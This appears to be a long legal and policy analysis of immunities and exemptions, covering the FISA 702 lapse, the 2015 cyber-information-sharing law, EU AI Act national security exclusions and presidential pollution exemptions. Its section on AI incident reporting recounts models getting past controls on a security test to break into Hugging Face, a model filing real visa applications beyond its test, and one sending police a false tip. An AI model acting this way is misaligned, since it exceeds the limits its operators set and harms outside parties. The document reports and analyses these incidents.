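The 2024 renewal was due to end in April 2026. Congress extended it to April 30 (Mondaq, *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*) and then to June 12. By June, Democrats were refusing to renew section 702 while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to President Trump, was acting director of national intelligence. On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218, and the next day section 702 expired for the first time since Congress created it.

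The surveillance continued because the court had reportedly approved the government's procedures for another year in March 2026, and existing orders remain valid until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives their last day as March 17, 2027. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the government cannot issue new directives to companies in the meantime. If that is right, an AI company that had no directive by June 12 cannot receive one unless Congress acts.

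The companies kept their immunity after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Congress had provided in advance for the immunity to continue for any directive still in force. Companies can still challenge those directives, and the court can still hold companies in contempt for disobeying them. The immunity for the years after 2001 is permanent because Section 802 is in a different part of FISA, which has no expiry date.

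Officials had some reason to worry that companies would stop cooperating. When section 702 was about to expire in April 2024, two major providers told the government they would stop complying, the Press Herald reported. Congress renewed the law within hours. Before the 2026 lapse, people on all sides of the debate expected any court challenge to fail, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The two providers were immune as long as they obeyed valid directives, so in 2024 they were presumably unsure whether the directives were still valid. A clear legal duty seems to matter to them at least as much as immunity does.

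With collection continuing, Congress was in no rush to act before the August recess, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported in July. Pressure to act returned after Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to finish by then because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other critics were holding out for major reforms. As of late November, Congress had not renewed the law.

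The main disputes are about whether the government should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans and which companies it can compel to help, not about immunity for companies that comply.

If nothing passes by March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and companies that obey those orders will be immune. But in June two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to authorize surveillance that would fill the gap. A company asked to help under such an order would be in much the same position as AT&T in 2001. The special ground for immunity in section 802 would not protect it, because that ground covers nothing after January 2007. It would need a written certification from the Attorney General that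 no court order was required, a condition that has been in the rules since 1978.

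## Liability protection for sharing cyber-threat information

Telephone companies needed immunity because they had given their customers' messages to the government. Companies that have just suffered a cyberattack may want to share less sensitive information, such as the internet address the attack came from or a copy of the malicious software. Before 2015, their lawyers often advised against it because watching a network for intruders can resemble illegal wiretapping, the evidence may contain customers' data, and sharing information with competitors can raise antitrust concerns.

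The first company hit by a cyberattack takes a legal risk if it warns others, who get most of the benefit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced that risk, on the security argument that the country is easier to defend if its companies warn one another. Congress set most of the Act to expire on September 30, 2025.

### What the Act protects

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as malicious software, security flaws and attackers' methods, and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks a known attack. Companies may share these indicators and measures with one another or with the federal government for cybersecurity purposes, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains, but they don't have to.

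A company that follows the Act's rules is immune from lawsuits over its monitoring or sharing. To get this protection when sharing with the federal government, it generally has to go through the Department of Homeland Security.

The Act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber-threat indicators or help one another deal with an attack. Unlike companies working under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, they do not need the Attorney General's approval, and no official chairs their meetings. This lack of supervision is less worrying than it would be for oil companies, because the exemption covers a much narrower subject and the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. A proposed antitrust exemption for AI developers borrows the Act's definitions.

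Shared indicators are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state, tribal and local public records laws, according to the official text on govinfo.

In return, a company must check what it shares and remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. It can use software to do this. The duty covers only information the company knows to be personal at the time of sharing, so it does not break the rule by overlooking a customer's name in a long log file.

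Suppose an attacker uses an AI agent to break into a hospital chain through a server the chain had neglected to update. The agent copies patients' records. The chain sends Homeland Security the attacker's internet address, the malicious software and a description of the flaw. It also warns rival hospitals.

| What happens next | Result under the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| An employee sues because the chain scanned network traffic for intruders | The court dismisses the case |
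| A patient sues because the chain shared data about the attack | The court dismisses the case if the chain followed the rule on personal data |
| A competitor alleges that the warning to rivals was collusion | There is no antitrust violation |
| Patients sue because the server was out of date | The case goes ahead |
| A regulator seeks a fine because the server was out of date | The regulator can proceed |

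The Act removes the added legal risk of reporting an attack, but a company can still be liable for failing to prevent it. Regulators cannot use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, but the neglect that allowed the attack may have been unlawful. A company that neglected its security therefore still has a good reason not to report the attack.

### How much companies have shared

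Serbu (2015) reported that while the White House was promoting liability protection in 2015, Homeland Security admitted that the protection alone would not persuade companies to share. The department was right. In 2016 it opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes threat indicators between participants' computers. Two years later, about 190 companies and other non-federal organizations were receiving data from the service, but only six were contributing any.

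The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service fell 93% from 2020 to 2022. A federal agency that had supplied much of the data stopped sharing it because of security concerns, and the service's managers had no strategy for recruiting contributors. The legal protections did not change in those years, so they cannot explain the drop. In a follow-up report in September 2025, the inspector general found that sharing had recovered but depended heavily on a few contributors.

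GAO found in 2018 that federal agencies had adopted the privacy safeguards the Act required. Experts in its November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity favored a long-term renewal of the Act, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The inspector general's figures cover only one government service. Companies also warn one another directly and through industry groups, and nobody publishes a comparable count of those warnings. The Act may well have done more for private sharing than for the government's own system, but the evidence is mostly statements by companies that want to keep the protection.

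### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress missed the original deadline and has since extended the Act only for months at a time, as part of spending bills.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | The Act lapses as a government shutdown begins |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revives it through January 30, 2026 |
| January 31, 2026 | It lapses again for a few days |
| February 3, 2026 | Congress extends it through September 30, 2026 |
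| September 2, 2026 | Congress moves the expiry to December 11, 2026 |

A lapse affects only new sharing, because the Act still protects anything companies shared before it expired. During the 2025 shutdown, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would also have protected sharing during the lapse, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The best evidence of how companies responded to the lapses comes from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. The alliance's members had already committed to sharing, so he may be poorly placed to notice companies that were deterred from starting. The lapses were also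 short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to end them. Still, the effect he described is much smaller than one would expect if immunity were the main reason companies share. Daniel also said the government was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money.

Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it through 2035. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act and wants any long renewal to include an amendment forbidding officials to pressure social media companies over what their users say. The sunset clause gives him leverage on this separate issue. Peters has accused him of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials and angered Paul with its work on online misinformation.

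Paul will lose the chairmanship in January, when Democrats take over the Senate, but the Act expires before then. Thirty-five groups backed the industry campaign for a ten-year renewal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They wanted the renewal included in the annual defense bill and argued that AI threats had made it urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to add definitions of newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers.

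### AI developers must report incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got past the controls on an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. Independent researchers had found some of them first, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

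President Trump responded at the end of September by creating a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He also signed a nonbinding agreement with leading developers on safety precautions.

The task force's first action followed a disclosure by Anthropic. During testing, one of the company's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. In October the task force told AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

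The demand was probably not a legal duty, though it sounded like one. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but they specified no penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on October 15. They assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over Claude, to design a reporting system.

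The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the agencies distinguish two kinds of incident. In a cybersecurity incident, someone or something attacks a computer system. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not it harms anyone outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face was both kinds of incident, while the visa applications look like only a control incident.

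### Who would get the November relief

On November 12 the task force recommended that agencies go easier on companies that report. News accounts disagree about which companies it meant.

*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), a Bloomberg story based on an unnamed official, presents liability relief as a "carrot" for AI developers and a turnaround from October's threats. Reuters, as Constantin relays it, describes two separate discussions. One was about national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The other was about letting banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The most detailed summary, Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), describes the relief as being for companies that are affected by AI-driven attacks and voluntarily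 report incidents or vulnerabilities in good faith.

The second reading is more likely because Reuters and a Center for Strategic and International Studies newsletter, as summarized by Newsroom America, both connect the relief with the targets of attacks, and later news fits their accounts. According to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on a Bloomberg report, the administration was preparing in early December to send agencies a presidential memorandum on a "safe harbor" for reporting cyber threats. The memorandum would direct agencies to review their policies so that the agencies can limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities or incidents. It would cover incidents that no law requires them to disclose. Companies would still be responsible for fixing the damage and preventing a repeat.

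These accounts do not exclude AI developers. Hugging Face would clearly qualify if it reported the July attack. OpenAI might also qualify if agencies treat a break-in by a company's own model as an incident the company can report. Anthropic's visa applications probably would not qualify unless agencies extend the relief to cover control incidents as well as cybersecurity incidents.

The accounts also differ on timing. In November, the recommended relief was to last at least 12 months, whereas in the Korean article, agencies have 12 months to put measures in place. If the article is right, many companies might not learn what protection they have until late 2027.

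### Would companies report more?

The argument for relief is that companies hide what the government punishes them for. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which explains what failed, who knew and when, is as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure. American aviation offers some support for the argument. Since the 1970s, a pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty, and the program has collected many reports. It does not offer this protection for accidents or crimes.

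Fear of punishment is only one cause of delay. In another incident, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. Legal relief would have done little to shorten the first two months of that delay, and better monitoring would have helped much more.

A memorandum would also leave many of the legal risks in place. The president can tell federal agencies how to use their discretion, but he cannot order courts to dismiss private lawsuits or stop state attorneys general from enforcing state law. Only Congress could do either, and the 2015 Act does so only for monitoring and sharing.

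In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that this is a bad time to weaken liability. He was writing about a different proposal, a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law. He observed that AI systems had caused an alarming rise in the discovery of security flaws over the previous six months, and warned that the bill could make the problem much worse. His concern applies in part to the memorandum. If attackers can find an old flaw in minutes, companies need more reason to fix it quickly, and a regulator's fine is one such reason.

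How much that matters depends on what agencies forgive. They could promise not to use a voluntary report as evidence but still investigate the failure by other means, which would encourage reporting without weakening deterrence much. Forgiving the failure itself would appeal more to companies, but a hospital could then neglect its servers and escape a fine by reporting the break-in. The case for forgiveness is even weaker for an AI developer whose own model carried out the break-in.

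## The national security exclusion in European privacy and AI law

Congress gave American telephone companies immunity for helping with surveillance. European governments argued that European Union privacy law did not cover such help. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU's members share control over trade and much of privacy law, but each runs its own intelligence services.

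The clause clearly stops the EU from directing French spies, but it's less clear whether EU law applies to a private company that the French government orders to help them. In 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that EU privacy law still applies to such companies. In 2024, governments secured a national security exclusion in the EU's AI Act that covers private companies too.

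### The fight over telephone records

A 2002 EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires telephone and internet companies to keep their customers' communications confidential. This includes traffic data, which show who contacted whom and when, and location data. Governments may limit this protection for national security, but only through proportionate measures.

In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that governments could not make companies store everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Some governments feared losing a tool they considered necessary for national security, and courts in Britain, France and Belgium asked whether the ruling also applied to national security measures.

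Privacy International, a campaign group, brought the British case in 2015, after a parliamentary report revealed that the intelligence agencies were collecting communications data in bulk. The agencies used a 1984 law that let ministers secretly order telephone companies to hand over the data. In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged rules that made companies store such data for a year and let the authorities analyze it automatically.

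The governments reasoned that the directive did not apply because these orders served national security, which the treaty leaves to them. They also had a precedent from 2006, when the Court held that airlines' transfers of passenger records to the United States fell outside an older data protection law because the transfers served public security. The Court ruled this way even though the airlines were private companies that had collected the records to sell tickets.

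### What the state does and what it makes a company do

The Court rejected this argument in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, both decided on October 6, 2020. The directive does not apply when an intelligence agency taps a cable with its own equipment, but it does apply when the government orders a telephone company to store or hand over data, because the company is then processing its customers' data, which the directive regulates. The directive also sets conditions for security measures, and those conditions would be pointless if every security measure fell outside it.

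The Court distinguished the 2006 airline case because the older law at issue there had excluded all processing for state security, whoever did it, while the directive excluded only the activities of the state. This difference is important for the AI Act.

The rulings left governments with considerable powers, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) summarizes.

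| What the government orders a company to do | Does EU law allow it? |
|---|---|
| Send everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies | No |
| Store everyone's traffic and location data as a standing precaution | No |
| Store the same data during a serious threat to national security | Yes, for a limited but renewable period, with independent review |
| Store data about particular groups or places | Yes, for a limited period and on objective criteria |
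| Store the internet addresses from which people communicate | Yes, for a limited period |
| Store customers' identities | Yes, with no fixed limit |
| Collect data in real time | Only about people validly suspected of involvement in terrorism, normally with prior review |

The third row describes the largest concession. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, but a terrorist threat can meet that test for years.

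The distinction also lets a government avoid the directive by doing the surveillance itself, which may be no less intrusive. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but in 2021 the separate court that enforces the Convention accepted bulk interception in principle, subject to strong safeguards.

### How governments responded

The French government asked the country's highest administrative court to disregard the ruling, arguing that the EU had exceeded its powers. The court declined in April 2021, but it found the terrorist threat serious enough to justify storing everyone's data and told the government to reassess the threat regularly. That October the prime minister ordered companies to store the data for a year, and the government has issued further annual orders since. Companies therefore kept storing much the same data, but the government now had to justify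 this periodically.

Belgium's constitutional court struck down the country's law, and parliament replaced it in 2022 with one that selects areas partly by their crime rates. A British tribunal declared the power under the 1984 law incompatible with EU law in 2021, but by then Britain had left the EU and replaced the 1984 law.

The Court of Justice kept to its position on traffic and location data. In a 2022 case brought by an Irishman convicted of murder, it held that even very serious crime does not count as a threat to national security. Later that year it rejected a German law that required companies to store location data for only four weeks and most of the other data for only ten. It was more lenient about internet addresses. In 2024 it allowed a French agency, under certain conditions, to use them to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement.

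Governments also tried to change the law itself. In 2021 they added a security exclusion covering both public and private actors to a proposed replacement for the ePrivacy Directive, as Plixavra Vogiatzoglou recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but by then almost the same wording was in the AI Act.

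### Article 2(3) of the AI Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia, which chaired the governments' negotiations later that year, added an exclusion for national security. The European Parliament left this exclusion out of its own version in 2023, but accepted one in the final negotiations that December.

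Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2(3) of the Act, which excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private supplier's system is therefore excluded on the same terms as an army's. The clause also excludes systems that stay outside the EU if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes.

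The national security exclusion places activities outside the law's scope and has no expiry date. Unlike a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, it needs no official's approval, and a company or agency initially decides for itself whether it qualifies.

Lawmakers gave their reasons in the Act's preamble, in *Recital 24* (reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu). They cited the treaty for both exclusions. For military AI, they also argued that international law was a more suitable way to regulate lethal force. For national security, they also cited the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already govern them. The military argument is better because the laws of war apply to every EU country, whereas national rules for intelligence agencies vary widely and many predate modern AI.

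Civil society groups objected throughout. In March 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2022) complained that the Slovenian text left it unclear whether the exclusion covered a company that developed military AI on its own initiative and without a government contract. It also asked about activities, such as peacekeeping, that need not involve lethal force. The final wording largely settles the first question in the company's favor. According to EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech*, ECNL and the campaign Stop Killer Robots opposed blanket exclusions and wanted a risk assessment before anyone deployed military AI.

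Critics feared, with some reason, that governments would label ordinary policing and border control "national security". Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation of more than 100 negotiating documents, which found that France and other countries had lobbied to let police and border authorities use AI that infers people's emotions. Greece had sought real-time biometric analysis of people in public places, including asylum seekers. These requests concerned the Act's law enforcement rules, not Article 2(3), but a government that did not get all it wanted from those rules has an incentive to call its work national security.

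The rules for facial recognition depend heavily on whether its use is labeled national security. Police may use it on live video of public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need authorization first. An intelligence agency, or a contractor working for one, can use the same software to gather intelligence without following these rules.

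### One program for a hospital and an intelligence agency

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks written reports by urgency. A hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, and an intelligence agency uses it to decide which intercepted messages analysts read first.

Emergency triage is a "high-risk" use under the AI Act. The company will have to manage the program's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027.

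| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company markets one program to both customers | Yes, the company must make the program comply, but the agency's security use is exempt |
| The agency buys the hospital's program and adapts it for intelligence work | Not to the agency's use |
| The company builds a version only for the agency's intelligence work | No |
| A contractor runs that version for the agency | No |
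| The agency lends its version to the hospital during an epidemic | Yes, and the hospital must make sure it complies |
| The police borrow it to rank tips about burglaries | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |

Most of these answers come from the preamble, which guides courts but is not binding on its own. The European Commission adopted the same reading in its February 2025 *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are also not binding.

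The company probably couldn't avoid its duties by changing the label. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system would still count as high-risk if the provider's terms of service ruled out high-risk uses but its marketing promoted them. By the same logic, a program labeled "for national security only" would not qualify for the exclusion if the company's brochure showed it in a hospital.

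Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find it profitable to build a separate version just to escape the Act. That seems right for this company, which must meet the requirements for the hospital anyway and would save little by dropping them for the agency. The exclusion is worth much more to companies that sell only to intelligence services, including some makers of the most intrusive surveillance tools.

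The national security exclusion may give less relief for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many different products. Article 2(3) mentions only AI "systems", while the Act's exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". If the difference is deliberate, a frontier developer that sells a model in Europe must still document it and meet its other duties for that model, even if one of its customers is an intelligence agency.

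### Could the telecom rulings narrow the exclusion?

Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net* because it does not distinguish between what a government does itself and what it does through companies. She adds that the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law and so overrides the AI Act. The second claim goes too far, because the Court was mainly interpreting a directive, and lawmakers can adopt a different rule in another law.

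The argument is stronger if it starts from the lawmakers' own justification for the security exclusion, which rests partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* that a national security purpose cannot by itself free a government from EU law. The EU also plainly has the power to regulate software sales, which are ordinary commerce. If the treaty does not require lawmakers to exclude private suppliers, judges have good reason to interpret the exclusion narrowly, as they usually do with exceptions to EU law.

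The strongest reply is that the EU may choose not to regulate something it could regulate. The ePrivacy Directive covered telephone companies and excluded only the state's own activities, so the Court could apply it to those companies without contradicting its text. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems by their purpose, whoever supplies them. The Court accepted in 2020 that the older data protection law in the airline case had worked the same way. To bring private suppliers back under the AI Act, the Court would have to override explicit wording, probably by finding that the exclusion violated fundamental rights.

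The reply is more convincing on whether private suppliers qualify at all. The Court has much more room to interpret "exclusively" and "national security". It has held that road safety and the organization of the courts are not national security, and its 2022 ruling on serious crime would make it hard for a police force to claim the exclusion for a murder investigation. Future disputes are likely to include border control. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency, as covered by the Act.

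Those Commission guidelines quote *Privacy International* on the limits of national security claims, yet accept that the exclusion protects private contractors. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 but left the security exclusion unchanged. As of early December 2026, the Court appears not to have ruled on the exclusion.

The telecom rulings can affect security uses of AI without any change to Article 2(3), because the AI Act leaves EU privacy law in force. Suppose a government ordered the hospital to give the agency all its patients' records so that the agency could train its own version of the program. The AI Act would not apply to the agency's version. But the hospital would be processing its patients' data, so the order would probably have to satisfy EU data protection law. The same reasoning would apply if a government ordered a chatbot company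 to hand over every user's conversations.

Someone would have to find out about the order before challenging it. Privacy International was able to sue because a parliamentary report had revealed the British program. The AI Act requires public authorities to register many of their high-risk systems, but intelligence agencies do not have to register excluded systems, so the people affected may never learn that they have a case.

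## Presidential exemptions from pollution and product-safety law

A US president can sometimes exempt a company in days, whereas European governments spent about two years getting a national security exclusion into the AI Act. In March 2025, a manager at Scrubgrass, a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin, emailed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ask for an exemption from an air pollution rule. He wrote that keeping compliance costs low was important "for the security of the United States". President Trump granted the exemption 11 days later, according to ProPublica's *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (2026).

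### Two conditions for an exemption

Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits for each industry on toxic air pollutants such as mercury, benzene and ethylene oxide. Section 112(i)(4) lets the president exempt a factory or power plant from a limit for up to two years if he determines that the technology to meet it "is not available" and that the exemption serves national security interests. He can extend the exemption repeatedly, by up to two years at a time. He has to report each exemption to Congress but doesn't need its approval. Trump reported the first group of exemptions in the White House's *House Document 119-40* (2025).

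The technology condition is stricter than the security condition, because a president can make a security argument for almost any large industry, but a company that could buy the necessary equipment shouldn't qualify. No president had used the provision before 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles*.

The EPA set up a mailbox for exemption requests, with a deadline of March 31, 2025. On its web page, *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*, the agency lists nine rules from 2024 and invites companies to explain why they qualify "while EPA reconsiders these rules". Two trade groups asked for a blanket exemption for about 640 chemical and refining companies, but the administration required each company to apply separately. The EPA told ProPublica that it forwarded the requests to the White House and played no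 role in the decisions. An EPA employee said the agency's experts had no input.

By October 2026 Trump had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, a New York Times investigation (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). They include 71 coal-fired power plants and nearly half of the commercial plants that sterilize medical equipment. A July 2025 proclamation covered 50 chemical plants, almost a quarter of those subject to the chemical rule, and Trump later added more. He also exempted all eleven American coke oven facilities, which make fuel for steel production. The exempted facilities still have to meet the older, weaker limits.

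### Was the technology unavailable?

In his first coal proclamation, Trump argued that the 2024 limits would close power plants and leave the country vulnerable to "electricity demand shortages" and dependence on foreign energy. The security argument for chemical plants was that other industries and emergency preparations depend on their products. On technology, the proclamations mostly just asserted that nothing commercially viable would be ready by the deadline.

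There is a good deal of evidence against that assertion. Several utilities had publicly said they were already installing controls to meet the new limits. Many of the chemical rule's requirements are for better working practices, such as more frequent leak checks, according to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*, an account by an environmental group involved in the litigation. The proclamations also contain basic errors. One exemption is for an Alabama plant that may not exist, so it is hard to see how anyone could have determined what technology was available there.

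Some companies made better arguments than those in the proclamations. Formosa Plastics wrote that its plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, needed more time to design and install equipment. If a factory can't install a device by the deadline, the device is arguably unavailable to it. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan mainly objected that new controls at its Arizona copper smelter would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and achieve little. That may be a good reason to change the rule, but high cost alone doesn't make a technology unavailable.

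### The lawsuits

Environmental and community groups have sued five times. Twelve groups brought the first case in June 2025, challenging the coal exemptions. They argued that the law requires a finding for each plant, but Trump had exempted 68 at once. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* records that Judge Paul Friedman put the case on hold in September because the EPA was reconsidering the coal rule itself. The groups asked him to restart it, warning that the agency could use such delays to "perpetually dodge review". He refused in November. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the stricter coal limits, before the court had considered whether the exemptions were legal.

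The chemical plant case got further. In March 2026 the challengers asked Judge Christopher Cooper to strike down the exemptions without a trial. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse supported them with a brief calling the proclamation "a cartoon version of presidential authority" (E&E News' *Whitehouse files court brief against EPA pollution exemptions* (2026)). Government lawyers asked Cooper to rule for them instead (U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026)). They had already argued that the groups had not shown injury from all 50 plants (Law360's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services et al v. Donald Trump et al*) and that the Clean Air Act bars the suit (Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Urges Dismissal of Pollution Exemption Suit* (2026)). As of early December, Cooper appears not to have ruled.

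The government has a serious argument that courts should leave the matter to the president. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review a president's decision to close a naval shipyard because the statute left the choice to his discretion. Section 112(i)(4) likewise bases exemptions on what the president "determines". But it also sets conditions for them. A judge can check whether a leak detector is on sale much more easily than whether the country's security depends on a chemical plant.

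The U.S. Senate's *No Passes for Polluters Act of 2026* (2026), which Whitehouse and Senator Adam Schiff introduced in April, would repeal section 112(i)(4). It would also require Congress to approve exemptions under three other parts of the Clean Air Act, including one for federal facilities. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump could veto the bill, so Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to take the power away from him.

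### Section 707 and the glyphosate order

The Defense Production Act protects companies from lawsuits rather than exempting them from a rule. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with" an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, if the government makes a steel mill fill a tank order first, a builder whose girders arrive late can't collect damages from the mill. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied the section to airliners that McDonnell Douglas delivered late because of the Vietnam War.

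It is much less clear whether section 707 protects companies from claims by people their products made ill. The government used the Act to make chemical companies supply Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans sued over illnesses, the companies settled for $180 million, and two of the companies asked the government to reimburse their share. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) because section 707 does not require the government to reimburse companies. The government had also argued that section 707 protects companies only from claims by customers whose orders were displaced, but the Court did not decide that question.

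On February 18, 2026, Trump invoked section 707 for producers of elemental phosphorus and glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. Phosphorus has military uses and is an ingredient of glyphosate. Bayer, which bought Roundup maker Monsanto in 2018, has faced tens of thousands of lawsuits from people who say the product gave them cancer.

The White House order *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* "confers all immunity provided for in section 707" and requires domestic producers to comply with the order. It lets the agriculture secretary direct production, and she can require companies to fill certain orders first, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Executive Order Prioritizes U.S. Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*. She must also ensure that her directions don't endanger any domestic producer's "corporate viability". That clause restricts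 what the secretary may order, but it doesn't require courts to limit damages.

A presidential order can't expand a statute, so the producers received only the protection section 707 already offered. That protection probably doesn't apply to most existing cancer suits. For example, a gardener who sprayed Roundup in 2010 is suing over a sale the company chose to make 16 years before the order.

The outcome of claims over future injuries is harder to predict. If the secretary told Bayer to make a certain quantity of glyphosate, the company could argue that any illness the chemical caused resulted "indirectly" from compliance. A plaintiff could reply that the secretary had not told the company to leave a cancer warning off the label. That reply would resemble the Supreme Court's air conditioner example in *Boyle*. Bayer's main argument about labels has been that federal pesticide law preempts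 state claims over missing warnings.

The company would also need an actual order to comply with. When families of meatpacking workers who died of COVID-19 sued Tyson Foods, Tyson pointed to an order Trump had issued under the Defense Production Act in April 2020 to keep meat plants open. Two federal appeals courts, deciding whether the suits belonged in federal court, found that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed it to.

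Representatives Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Chellie Pingree, a Democrat, introduced a bill to undo the glyphosate order. No court appears to have decided whether the order blocks a cancer suit.

Section 707 could matter more to an AI developer than to Bayer, because the government might actually have to compel the developer. If the Pentagon had used the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, Anthropic could have claimed protection from lawsuits over any resulting harm, which would have given it one less reason to resist the order.

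### AI data centers and their power plants

None of the nine rules in the EPA's invitation applies to data centers, so the air pollution exemptions help AI companies only indirectly, by keeping coal plants cheaper to run. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, partly over fears that AI and other growing industries would lack electricity. In Franklin County, Missouri, where one of the country's largest coal plants benefits from the weaker rules, the county has recommended approving a data center. The leader of a local environmental group told ProPublica she fears the plant will stay open for years to supply such projects.

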